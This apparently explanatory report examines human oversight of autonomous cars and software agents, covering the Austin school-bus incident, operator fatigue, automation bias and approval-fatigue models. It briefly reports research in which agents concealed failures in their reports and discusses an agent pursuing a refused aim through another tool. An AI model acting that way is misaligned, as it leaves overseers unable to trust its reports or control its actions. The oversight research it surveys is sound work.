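### Four forms of request

| Form | Example | What the operator has to do | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | "Is this lane closed?" | Check one fact | One slip reverses the answer |
| Choice among plans | "Left lane, right lane or wait?" | Compare the options | The best option is missing |
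| Open question | "How should I get past this lorry?" | Work out a solution | The agent misinterprets the reply |
| Takeover | A person moves the car | Understand the scene and keep acting | The person's mistake becomes the car's |

The forms near the top are usually faster because the agent has already done more of the thinking, but the operator then depends on the agent having asked about the right thing. An open question takes longer, but it lets the operator point out that the agent has misunderstood the situation.

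In a takeover, the person also carries out the manoeuvre. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) defines this as remote driving even when the vehicle proposes the path and the operator only steers along it by hand.

Approving a plan requires more judgment than answering a question of fact, even when both take a yes or no. An operator asked "Is this lane closed?" has to check one fact, while an operator asked "May I make two lane changes?" has to consider the traffic in both lanes, the road beyond and anything the car has failed to notice. Motional and May Mobility both use requests for approval, as do most coding agents when they need permission for an action.

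Showing the operator a proposed plan also encourages agreement. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point to research on anchoring, in which people agree with a machine's decision more often if they see it before making their own. Agreeing is also less work, because a Motional operator who rejects a plan may have to suggest another. The company's performance measures include the time taken to resolve a request.

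An operator's record may not show that they are approving plans unread. If 95 of an agent's 100 plans are sound, an operator who approves them all is right 95% of the time and catches none of the five bad ones. To know whether approvals work, a company has to count how many bad plans its operators stop.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the interface could record the person's own view before showing the agent's recommendation, or offer several options instead of a single plan to accept or reject. They make these proposals in a position paper, where they call for tests of such designs and cite early evidence that people dislike interfaces that reduce overreliance. Recording a view first also takes time, so it makes most sense for decisions with serious consequences. A simpler change is to add "I can't tell" as an answer to every yes-or-no question. KnowNo includes a similar answer, "an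 option not listed here", in its multiple-choice questions, but the language model uses it, not the person.

### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, drove past a school bus that was picking up children, after an operator told the car that this was not a school bus with active signals. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a preliminary account in March.

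According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus had stopped in the right westbound lane of an undivided road at about 7:55 am, in clear daylight. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. The empty Waymo car, heading east, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

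The Waymo car sent an operator in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by on its right. The operator answered "No", and the Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

The car's first reaction was therefore correct. It stopped when other drivers did not, and it asked about the right thing.

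NTSB has not determined a probable cause or explained the operator's answer, so the explanations here are guesses. The lights may have been hard to see on video, or the operator may have looked at the wrong vehicle. Other drivers were going past, which could have made the bus look inactive. The question also has two parts, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so "No" could have been an answer to either.

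The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raised two other possibilities, that the operator had no US driving licence or that a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The first seems unlikely, because Waymo's operators with only foreign licences work abroad and this one was in Michigan. A normal network delay also explains little. The car had already stopped for the bus when it sent its question, so the video would probably have had to be many seconds old to show the bus without active signals.

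The operator's answer may not fully explain why the car moved. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its software because cars that stopped for school buses sometimes set off again too soon, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes. NTSB's account shows that the car moved after the answer, but not that it would have waited without one.

NTSB is also investigating a 25 March incident in which a Waymo car passed another Austin school bus, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that in November the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, opened its own query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected NTSB's final report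 12 to 24 months after the investigation began, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

### Why the car did not reject the answer

All seven companies assured Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his staff cite the Austin case as a reason to doubt it. Two of the companies' examples help explain how both sides could be right, because in each the vehicle has strong evidence of its own. In the set of letters that opens with Interiano, Motional writes that its car will not proceed if it detects an object in the planned path. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

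The car in Austin had asked because its own evidence was apparently not enough. A small calculation shows why that matters. When someone gives an answer, the odds that a danger is real change as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(answer if the danger is real) / P(answer if it is not)

Suppose operators are right 98% of the time, whatever the question. They would miss 2% of dangers and correctly report no danger in 98% of safe cases.

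- A car is 99.9% sure that an object is in its path, which is odds of 999 to 1. The operator says the path is clear. The odds fall to 999 × 0.02 / 0.98, or about 20 to 1. The car should still be about 95% sure of the object, so it refuses to move.
- A car cannot tell whether a bus's signals are active, so the odds are 1 to 1. The operator says they are not. The odds fall to 0.02 / 0.98, or about 1 to 49. The car is now 98% sure that it may go.

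The operator is equally reliable in both cases, but the same mistake is dangerous in only one of them. Real cars may not combine evidence this way. Still, any machine that asks for help because it cannot judge something will also struggle to judge the reply, so it is least able to reject a wrong answer when it most needs help.

Waymo writes that its software can reject any guidance it classifies as unsafe, which covers both answers to questions and suggested paths. A path is probably easier to check than an answer, because the car can compare it with what its sensors detect. In Austin the operator gave only a statement of fact, and the car chose its own path.

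A fixed rule could require a car that has stopped for what might be a school bus to wait until the bus moves off or a second source confirms that the signals are inactive. This would sometimes delay traffic behind a parked bus, but the car would no longer depend on one person's reading of a video image.

### When delay matters

Companies told Senator Markey's staff that their average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. The staff cite research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance.

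At 30 mph, a car travels about 4 metres in 300 milliseconds. With a delay that long, a person steering it remotely sees the road from about 4 metres back, and each correction also arrives late.

For advice, the total age of the information when the agent acts on it matters more than network speed. If an operator takes ten seconds to reply, a school bus can put out its stop arms in that time. May Mobility says its system blocks expired commands. Software agents need this safeguard even more, because an approval may arrive hours after the request, when colleagues have changed the files or the database.

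### What a software agent should send

An agent that asks "May I run the cleanup script?" has sent a question that takes a second to answer and several minutes to answer well. The operator has to find out what the script does, which database it will affect and whether anyone can undo the result. A better request would supply those facts:

- Intended action: delete 4,200 accounts from the live customer database.
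- Evidence: none of the owners has logged in for three years, but 37 have unpaid invoices.
- Consequences: the owners lose access, and the company loses its record of the 37 debts.
- Reversibility: a backup from 2 am exists. Restoring it takes three hours and erases everything that customers have done since.
- Alternatives: archive the accounts, or delete only the 4,163 without unpaid invoices.
- Expiry: the approval lapses after an hour, or sooner if the list of accounts changes.

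Most people who saw this would choose one of the alternatives. The 37 invoices are the deciding fact, so they should be near the top. A long explanation can hide such a fact, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can also increase misplaced trust.

The agent should not be the only source of these facts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures in their reports, and a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Ordinary code can count the accounts in a trial run that deletes nothing, and the backup system can supply the time of the last backup. The interface can show the agent's explanation separately. If the agent wrote that the accounts were all inactive and debt-free, the operator would see that the facts contradicted the explanation.

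Software can also reject bad approvals, much as a car will not drive into an object. A database can block the deletion of more than 1,000 records at once, and a deployment system can block code that fails its tests. These checks work whether the mistake came from the agent or the operator. But if the only record of a customer agreeing to the deletion is an ambiguous email, no database query can establish whether they did. As with the question about the bus, the agent is asking for a judgement that it cannot check afterwards.

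If an operator approves an action that now looks unsafe, the agent should hold off and return the request with its reason. But if the operator tells it to stop, it should stop, even if it considers the action safe. When an operator refuses a request, the agent should also not pursue the same aim by another method. For example, if it may not delete the accounts, it should not disable them through another tool.

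### When a second operator should confirm

Operators' mistakes often share a cause, which makes a second operator less useful. If operators are wrong 2% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two of them will both be wrong in only 0.04% of cases. But if half of their mistakes happen because the image or summary would mislead anyone, they will agree on the wrong answer in about 1% of cases, so a second operator only halves the error rate.

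A second opinion is therefore worth more if the second person doesn't see the first answer and works from different evidence, such as another camera angle or the raw log instead of the agent's summary. Mitchell and colleagues add that the person who oversees an agent should not benefit when its output is approved. For example, an engineer whose release depends on the agent's change is a poor choice to confirm it.

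Confirming every answer would take too much time. Spending three more minutes on each of 1,000 requests a day would add 50 hours of work, while doing so for only 30 would add an hour and a half. Confirmation is best suited to actions that could cause serious, irreversible harm, where no automatic check would catch a mistake and the agent can safely wait. Only an answer that lets the agent go ahead needs confirming. If the operator in Austin had answered "Yes", the car should have stayed where it was, and an error would have caused a short delay.

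If the two operators disagree, the agent should keep waiting while someone more experienced looks at the case. The company should keep a record of these disagreements, because if operators often disagree on a type of question, it probably needs better evidence or clearer wording.

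## How fatigue and boredom change error rates

Even a clear question with good evidence gets a wrong answer if the operator is not paying attention. People usually call this fatigue, but the word covers at least five problems:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Time on task | An operator misses more bad plans in the second half-hour than in the first |
| Overload | Requests arrive faster than the operator can read them |
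| Underload | Nothing happens for 20 minutes, and the operator is daydreaming when a request arrives |
| Rarity | Nearly every plan is fine, so the operator stops expecting a bad one |
| Habitual agreement | The agent is usually right, so the operator approves before checking |

Several causes of error can affect the same person at once, and they need different remedies. A rest may help with the effects of long time on task, but it does not address errors that occur because bad plans are rare.

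### Time on task

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of people watching for rare signals. In his clock test, participants watched a pointer move in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to concentrate had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also reduced it markedly. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since 1948.

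According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it occurring in the first 15, and appears sooner when the task is difficult.

A fall in detections can have more than one cause. Suppose an operator starts a shift by rejecting 80% of bad plans and, by mistake, 10% of good ones. An hour later the operator rejects only 66% of the bad ones. If mistaken rejections have also fallen, to 4.5%, the operator can still tell good plans from bad ones but now wants stronger evidence before objecting. If mistaken rejections are still at 10%, the operator has become worse at telling them apart. Signal detection theory separates these cases with a measure of sensitivity:

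d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here a hit is a rejected bad plan, a false alarm is a rejected good one, and z converts each percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. The operator's d′ is 2.1 at the start of the shift. An hour later it is still 2.1 in the first case but has fallen to 1.7 in the second.

Psychologists have argued since 1963 about whether people doing vigilance tasks become less sensitive to signals or more reluctant to report them. A review of the 1970s experiments found that people consistently became more reluctant, and that their sensitivity often did not change. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies then found a loss of sensitivity in most of their 138 test conditions. Critics replied that many vigilance tasks are so easy that people raise almost no false alarms. Growing reluctance then has almost no false alarms left to reduce, so it shows up only as missed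 signals and looks like lost sensitivity.

Newer methods also account for lapses, moments when the person is not attending to the task at all. Klein and Feltmate describe a large dataset in which the evidence for lost sensitivity disappeared once researchers allowed for lapses. They still think it would be wrong to conclude that sensitivity never declines.

A company needs to know why its operators miss bad plans, because each cause has a different remedy. An operator who is reluctant to reject plans may need a reminder of what bad ones look like, one whose attention lapses needs an interruption, and one who can no longer tell good plans from bad needs a clearer display or a rest. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, argue that detection rates alone cannot separate these causes. A company therefore has to record how often its operators reject good plans as well as how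 often they miss bad ones.

These experiments resemble some operators' jobs more than others. A Waymo operator does not have to notice a silent signal on a dial, because the car sends a request. An operator who approves a long run of plans is closer to Mackworth's volunteers, because no alert marks a bad plan.

### Does a mental resource run out?

One explanation of the vigilance decrement is that attention draws on a limited resource that shrinks with use and recovers with rest. The main alternative is that people still have the capacity but gradually give more of it to other thoughts because the task is unrewarding.

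*Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) tested the two accounts on 595 students. Each student watched characters flash about once a second for nine minutes and had to press a key for every zero, but not for a D or a backward D. Every student had a ten-second pause after each of the five blocks, and half saw their accuracy for that block during the pause.

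Without feedback, the students detected about 3 percentage points fewer zeros with each block, compared with a decline of less than 1 point per block with feedback. Sensitivity fell strongly without feedback but barely changed with it. The pauses were equally long, so extra rest cannot explain the difference. The result also suggests that nine minutes of work had not used up a resource, because seeing a percentage on a screen should not have restored it.

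That is good evidence against a simple depletion account, but a nine-minute task cannot show what happens in the tenth hour of a shift. Robison and colleagues also found four published studies in which feedback failed to improve vigilance. In some other studies, however, even false feedback helped, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from keeping people engaged and not from the information itself.

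A related theory, ego depletion, held that using self-control on one task leaves less of it for the next. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) tested the theory in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants and found an effect close to zero. This weakens the case for a general supply of mental energy that runs down with use, but it does not cast doubt on the vigilance decrement, which researchers have observed many times.

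Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory explains the decline. They describe new studies in which more motivated or interested participants let their minds wander less and sustained their performance better.

A company can partly test the explanations on its own staff. If operators who approve too readily on Friday afternoon are careful again on Monday morning, rest probably helps. If they are just as careless on Monday, they have probably formed a habit that longer breaks will not change.

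### Too much and too little to do

Overloaded operators make mistakes because they have less time for each decision, which is one reason to keep utilisation below about 70%. A fast pace of work can also wear down judgement over a session. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment by Raja Parasuraman in which people listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. Some listened for a tone hidden in noise. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing it with a memory of earlier tones. Sensitivity fell only in the group with both the memory task and the faster rate.

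The 1995 analysis also found losses in many other conditions, so this combination is not the only risky one. Still, it suggests an easy precaution for reviewing agents' work, which is to show the old and new versions of a file side by side so that the operator does not have to remember the old one.

Underload has almost the opposite cause. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), 30 people supervised a group of simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The vehicles were mostly autonomous and needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time.

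More attention did not always mean better results. The best performer was attentive for most of the session, but the second-best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it. The second-best performer checked the screen at regular intervals and did other things in between. Four of the top five performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

May Mobility keeps operators' phones out of reach and blocks general web browsing, and Waymo bans personal devices from its operations floor. These rules make sense when requests arrive steadily, but on a quiet night shift they may only replace a visible distraction with daydreaming. Giving operators a second useful task that they can drop at once, such as auditing finished work, might keep them more alert, although the experiment did not test this.

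### When real problems are rare

In most fleets, nearly all the requests an operator sees are routine. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not to a clinic's ordinary workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When some of them read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

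Klein and Feltmate's review helps explain why. In a 1969 experiment, people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and reported when one disc was slightly larger. Researchers varied the share of rows with a larger disc from 2% to 36%. When such rows were rarer, people found a smaller share of them but also raised fewer false alarms, so they had become more reluctant to report a larger disc. Their ability to tell the two kinds of row apart did not fall during the session.

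People also expect too many targets at first and report too many. As they learn how rare targets are, their reports come to match the true rate. An analysis of 30 studies supports this as a major reason for the vigilance decrement. Some of what looks like tiredness is therefore learning, and an operator who has rested will still know that bad plans are rare.

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) challenged the finding. When people could correct their previous answer, the extra misses largely disappeared. Many had apparently seen the target just as they pressed "no". Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then used harder images that resembled airport luggage, and people still often missed rare targets even when they could correct their answers.

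If operators have five seconds to cancel an approval before it takes effect, they will catch some slips of the finger. The delay will not help an operator who never noticed the problem.

### Agreeing out of habit

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it adequately, can affect even people who are rested and have plenty of time. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale for suspected cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI system, and some of these ratings were deliberately wrong.

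| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. That group had only five people, so its figure is uncertain.

These radiologists started agreeing with the machine without first working through hundreds of approvals. Approval fatigue is the separate claim that people read less carefully as routine approvals accumulate. It is plausible, because skipping the check on a harmless request saves effort and does no harm, but the evidence is much thinner than for automation bias. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, proposes a study to measure how reviewers' reliability changes as they approve agents' actions, and believes it would be the first to do so.

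A company could distinguish automation bias from approval fatigue by having some operators write down their own answer before they see the agent's proposal. If these operators catch more bad plans than the others starting with the first request of the day, the problem is automation bias. If they do better only after many requests, approval fatigue is more likely.

### Long working days

Radiologists provide some of the best evidence about long sessions, although the findings are mixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at workshops. The radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. They raised more false alarms later in the morning, whereas people in vigilance experiments usually raise fewer as time passes.

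Another study they cite compared 117,402 preliminary reports by trainee radiologists with the final versions that senior staff had reviewed. The two versions became less similar over the working day. Similarity recovered around midday, probably because of the lunch break, but less so towards the end of the week. Similarity is only a rough guide to accuracy, since a senior radiologist may rewrite a sentence that was already correct.

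*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from 1997 in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings. It also mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, when the typical load was about 50, though one mistake cannot show that the workload caused it.

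Radiologists are only loosely comparable to remote operators, because they examine one difficult image after another, while a robotaxi operator answers short questions of many kinds. The figures show that trained professionals' performance can change by ten percentage points or more within a working day, but not at which hour a Waymo or Aurora operator starts making more errors.

### Software that allows for a tired person

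Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which software decides, case by case, whether to answer by itself or pass the case to a person. Most such systems assume that the person is equally accurate all day. Zhang and colleagues' system, FALCON, instead assumes that accuracy rises during a short warm-up and later declines. If n is the number of cases the person has handled in the session, accuracy during the warm-up is

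w(n) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) × (n / n_peak)²

and after that

w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp(k(n − n_mid)))

- w₀, w_peak and w_base are the accuracy at the start, at its best and when the person is exhausted.
- n_peak is the case at which the warm-up ends.
- n_mid is the case at which half of the decline has happened.
- k sets how steep the decline is.

In one of the paper's examples, a person's accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and can fall to 70%. In a session of 200 cases, it peaks at the tenth case, is still about 98% after 50, then drops to 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

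FALCON decides whether the person or the software answers each case, based on the case and n, the person's workload so far. Passing a case to the person raises n by one, which affects the person's accuracy on every later case, while n stays the same if the software answers. The system learns by trial and error which choices give the most correct answers over the whole session, so it can save the person's most accurate periods for the cases where the person helps most.

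A designer also sets a range for the person's share of cases, such as 55% to 65%. During training, a penalty grows whenever the system goes outside this range. Without these limits, the system might send the person so many cases that they become exhausted, or it might stop sending them any.

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, scoring each system by its accuracy averaged over every possible split of the work between software and person. FALCON scored 74.0 on a set with 100 types of object, compared with 71.0 for the best rival. It led by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the other three sets. The lead was largest when the simulated person tired quickly. When the person stayed above 80% accuracy and the rival systems had trained on that pattern, FALCON led by less than a point.

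Under the heading "real-world human studies", the paper applies the 1997 mammography curve to a simulated person who classifies images of colon tissue. Nobody took part in a new experiment. FALCON again beat the other systems, which shows that it can handle one realistic pattern of decline, but not that it would help a real team.

The model also leaves out recovery during a session and differences in how tiring cases are, both of which matter on a shift. Without recovery, the software cannot learn when to suggest a break.

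Mou and colleagues' system does not assume a particular curve. It passes a case to the person if

P(the person is right now) ≥ P(the software is right)

If the software estimates an 88% chance that its answer is correct, it should pass the case to someone who is currently right 95% of the time, but not if that person's accuracy has dropped to 80%. The software estimates current accuracy by learning how the person's performance tends to change over a session and checking whether their recent answers were correct.

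The team modelled its simulated people on three real workers from a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 images. Compared with a system that ignored time, the team's system raised accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. When the team replayed the three workers' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

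Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern. Withholding all feedback about the person's answers reduced the benefit by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the person departed from the pattern, but it still added at most 0.58 points. A further test on chest X-rays produced larger gains, but it was a stress test in which the team deliberately exaggerated how much radiologists vary, so those gains are not a forecast.

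The three workers were also unusual, since accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session for only 18 of the 2,571 workers. For short, easy work, most people may not need a system like this.

Both systems let the software make more decisions alone when the person gets tired. That is sensible for sorting photographs, but an operator's tiredness is not a good reason to let an agent delete customer records. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can reduce human oversight when the software is wrong. With a fleet, it is usually better to pause the agent and send its request to an operator who has just started work.

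Mou and colleagues' system measures a person's accuracy only on the cases it passes to them, so if it stops passing cases to someone who is tired, it cannot detect when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest passing that person an occasional case to check.

### A model of approval fatigue

Turan studied coding agents that need a person's approval for risky actions. A program called a guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, lets low-scoring actions go ahead and sends the rest to a reviewer. If the reviewer never tired, sending more actions could only make the system safer. Turan asked what happens if each request makes the reviewer a little less reliable.

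In the model, the reviewer's reliability on request number ℓ is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With C at 25, the reviewer judges the first 25 requests perfectly. Reliability then falls by 0.02 with each request, so it is 0.5 at the fiftieth. It reaches the floor of 0.2 at the sixty-fifth, and from then on the reviewer lets four in five dangerous actions through.

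The test used 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Turan had labelled 83 of them as needing approval or a block. If the guard sends few actions to the reviewer, it lets dangerous ones through, but sending many tires the reviewer, who then misses dangerous ones.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the guard sends everything |
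|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the reliability curve and did not measure it. As Turan acknowledges, a curve in which reliability falls with every extra request tends to produce a best share below 100%. The exact percentages also depend on a deliberately difficult set of actions and a guard that handled them badly. To avoid approving any dangerous action on its own, the guard had to send nearly all of the safe ones to the reviewer too.

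The finding that more oversight can make a system less safe also depends on one person reviewing everything without a rest. Under the model's formula, five reviewers with a capacity of 25 would catch every dangerous action if they reviewed 25 actions each. So would one reviewer who recovered fully after every 25 requests. The model therefore supports adding reviewers or breaks as much as reducing requests.

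Turan also examined whether reviewers agree on what is risky, using three personas played by a language model, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic persona labeled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one labeled 45 safe. Real engineers may disagree more or less than that, so a company should have several of its own staff label the same actions before it calls any of their answers errors.

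### How long operators work

The set of letters that opens with Interiano shows how differently companies organise this work.

| Company | Working time | Breaks | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week | Lunch and other breaks, away from the workstation | Time off for fatigue and protection for staff who report it |
| May Mobility | 6 hours 55 minutes of active work | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus a 30-minute lunch | A questionnaire and a manager's check before each shift |
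| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of active work | Two of 15 minutes, plus a 30-minute lunch | No more than five days in a row, and software that detects inattention |
| Waymo | Shifts of about nine hours, such as 9 pm to 6 am | Operators can log out when tired | A programme that assesses mental overload |

Zoox says that its operators take regular breaks and that supervisors watch their performance in real time. Nuro describes a fatigue programme but does not give hours. Motional's letter does not describe a fatigue programme.

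May Mobility's schedule follows the vigilance research most closely, but 75 minutes is still well past the point where performance falls in many laboratory tasks. If Tesla spaces its three breaks evenly, its operators work for nearly two hours at a stretch. Aurora's 12-hour shifts are the longest, but Aurora does not say in its letter how often operators have a request to answer. If they get only a few an hour, boredom would be the main danger, but not if they are busy throughout. The night shifts also cause sleep loss, which makes vigilance decline faster.

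Waymo's log-out system is the most flexible. When an operator logs out, the software immediately stops assigning them requests and gives their work to someone else. This is possible because the operators share a pool and each exchange is short. However, the system relies on operators noticing that they are tired, and an operator who approves out of habit may feel fine. Breaks also matter most on busy evenings, when colleagues would have to absorb the extra work.

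None of the seven letters gives error rates by hour of the shift, so outsiders cannot tell which schedule works best. The companies probably have the data to calculate these rates, since Waymo measures whether answers are correct and how long they take, Tesla audits a random selection of requests, and May Mobility keeps a database of its operators' interactions. A regulator could ask for error rates at the start, middle and end of a shift without learning how often the cars need help, the number companies most want to protect.

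### Which remedies are worth using

**Breaks** are the natural remedy for the effects of time on task, and long-standing evidence supports them. Short breaks can help, as the experiment with 30-second interruptions showed, but they are not always enough. Robison and colleagues' students had a break about every two minutes, and those without feedback still got worse. Scheduled breaks are safer than voluntary ones because they do not depend on operators judging their own condition.

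**Rotation** between kinds of work has less direct support. Mackworth's telephone call helped without giving people much rest, so a change of activity may itself help. An operator could approve plans for 40 minutes and then audit finished work. Rotating people between unfamiliar projects is less attractive because they would spend much of the time catching up.

**Sending fewer routine requests** relieves overload and makes real problems a larger share of what operators see, but the filter will sometimes approve a dangerous request. Suppose an operator gets 200 requests a day, four of them dangerous, and catches 60% of the dangerous ones, so that 1.6 get through on average. A filter then approves 150 requests automatically, including one dangerous one. The operator now has to catch 80% of the other three to match the old result. If the operator catches 90%, the average falls to 1.3. A company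 should therefore measure what its filter lets through before assuming that a shorter queue is safer. It should also avoid cutting the queue so far that operators have almost nothing to do.

**Planted test cases** are requests with a known right answer that the company mixes in with real ones. Airport X-ray machines similarly insert images of fictional weapons into pictures of real luggage. Waymo already trains operators with recordings of real events, so it could add a scene like the school bus in Austin to an ordinary shift. The software must keep test answers from reaching live agents.

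Adding dangerous test requests to an operator's queue can reduce misses as well as measure them. If one in 100 real requests is dangerous, adding four dangerous tests raises the dangerous share of what the operator sees to about 5%. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. Operators will probably also reject more good plans, which is worth accepting for irreversible actions but not for every minor edit.

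A few attention checks are not enough to catch a short lapse. The crowd workers in Mou and colleagues' dataset each had ten checks among their 200 images. One worker passed nine of them but was right only about 15% of the time for about 20 images in the middle of the session. With a check about every 20 images, a lapse that long may include only one.

Tests are better at measuring a whole team. If ten operators each get two tests a day, a company has 400 results after 20 working days. If they miss 40, the true miss rate is probably between 7% and 13%. Splitting the results across an eight-hour shift leaves 50 for each hour, and five misses out of 50 could mean a true rate anywhere from 3% to 22%. A company would need several months of tests to find out whether the eighth hour is worse than the second.

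Tracking operators' accuracy and showing it to them takes little effort, and the students' results suggest that it can nearly remove a short-term decline. For many approvals, nobody finds out for weeks whether the answer was right, so the company can plant tests whose answers it already knows. The accuracy score should count rejected good plans as errors. Otherwise, the easiest way to get a perfect score is to refuse everything unusual.

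Penalizing mistakes can make error rates harder to measure. Waymo withdraws an operator's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining before reinstatement. That protects riders from someone who has misunderstood a rule, but it also gives operators a reason to hide slips and near misses. Mou and colleagues warn that records of a person's accuracy could be used to monitor individual workers, and they recommend using them only to assign cases. If operators can admit that they approved something too quickly without losing a day's work, the company has a chance to stop the agent before it acts.

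## How one correction reaches every agent

An operator's answer settles one request, but the company can also use it to train the fleet's shared policy. Every machine may then be able to handle that situation without asking, or may repeat the operator's mistake if the answer was wrong.

Requests about stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, which suggests how much a fleet can improve. The ratio of these requests to all others fell from 9:1 to about 1:16, so unless the others became about 140 times more common, the cars now need far less help with obstacles. In the set of letters that opens with Interiano, Motional credits better lane changes and other avoidance skills, and says its remote interactions showed it what to improve. It does not say how much of the gain came from training on operators' answers and how much from engineers who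 studied the requests and rewrote the software.

### From one answer to a new release

Suppose a car stops at a blocked pickup area and proposes to wait, and an operator tells it to change lanes twice instead. Turning that answer into something the whole fleet can use takes six steps:

1. **Log it.** The company saves the sensor data, the car's proposal, what the operator saw, the answer, what the car then did, and the software version.
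2. **Label it.** Someone decides whether the answer was right and what it should teach. Two lane changes may have been sensible only because the outer lane was empty.
3. **Add it to the shared data.** The developer chooses how often training should use the new example compared with older ones.
4. **Retrain the policy.**
5. **Test the new version**, including on situations that have nothing to do with pickup areas.
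6. **Release it**, preferably to a few cars first.

Labelling takes more judgement than it seems. In the first stage of *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with up to 96 robots by Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, people took over robot arms that were about to fail. The team trained only on stretches where a person had controlled the arm for a full second. It also threw out the start of each takeover, because people hesitate or jerk the arm at first.

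The team also filtered out the examples where the policy's prediction was furthest from the person's action. This protects the policy from careless corrections, but it may also remove the most useful ones. The team acknowledges that a large difference does not prove the person was wrong.

Moving data is now the quick part of spreading a correction. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the delays in a fleet of 16 robots. Data from a finished attempt took a median of 41 seconds to reach the training system, and a new policy took a median of 38 seconds to reach a robot. A correction can therefore spread through a fleet in minutes if nobody checks it first.

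### Pooling the data or merging the policies

Most fleets that learn send their data to one place and train one policy on all of it. The alternative is to let each machine train its own copy and then combine the copies. In federated learning, the best-known version, the data stays on the machine and only the changed parameters travel. The standard way to combine them is a weighted average:

θ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) θₖ

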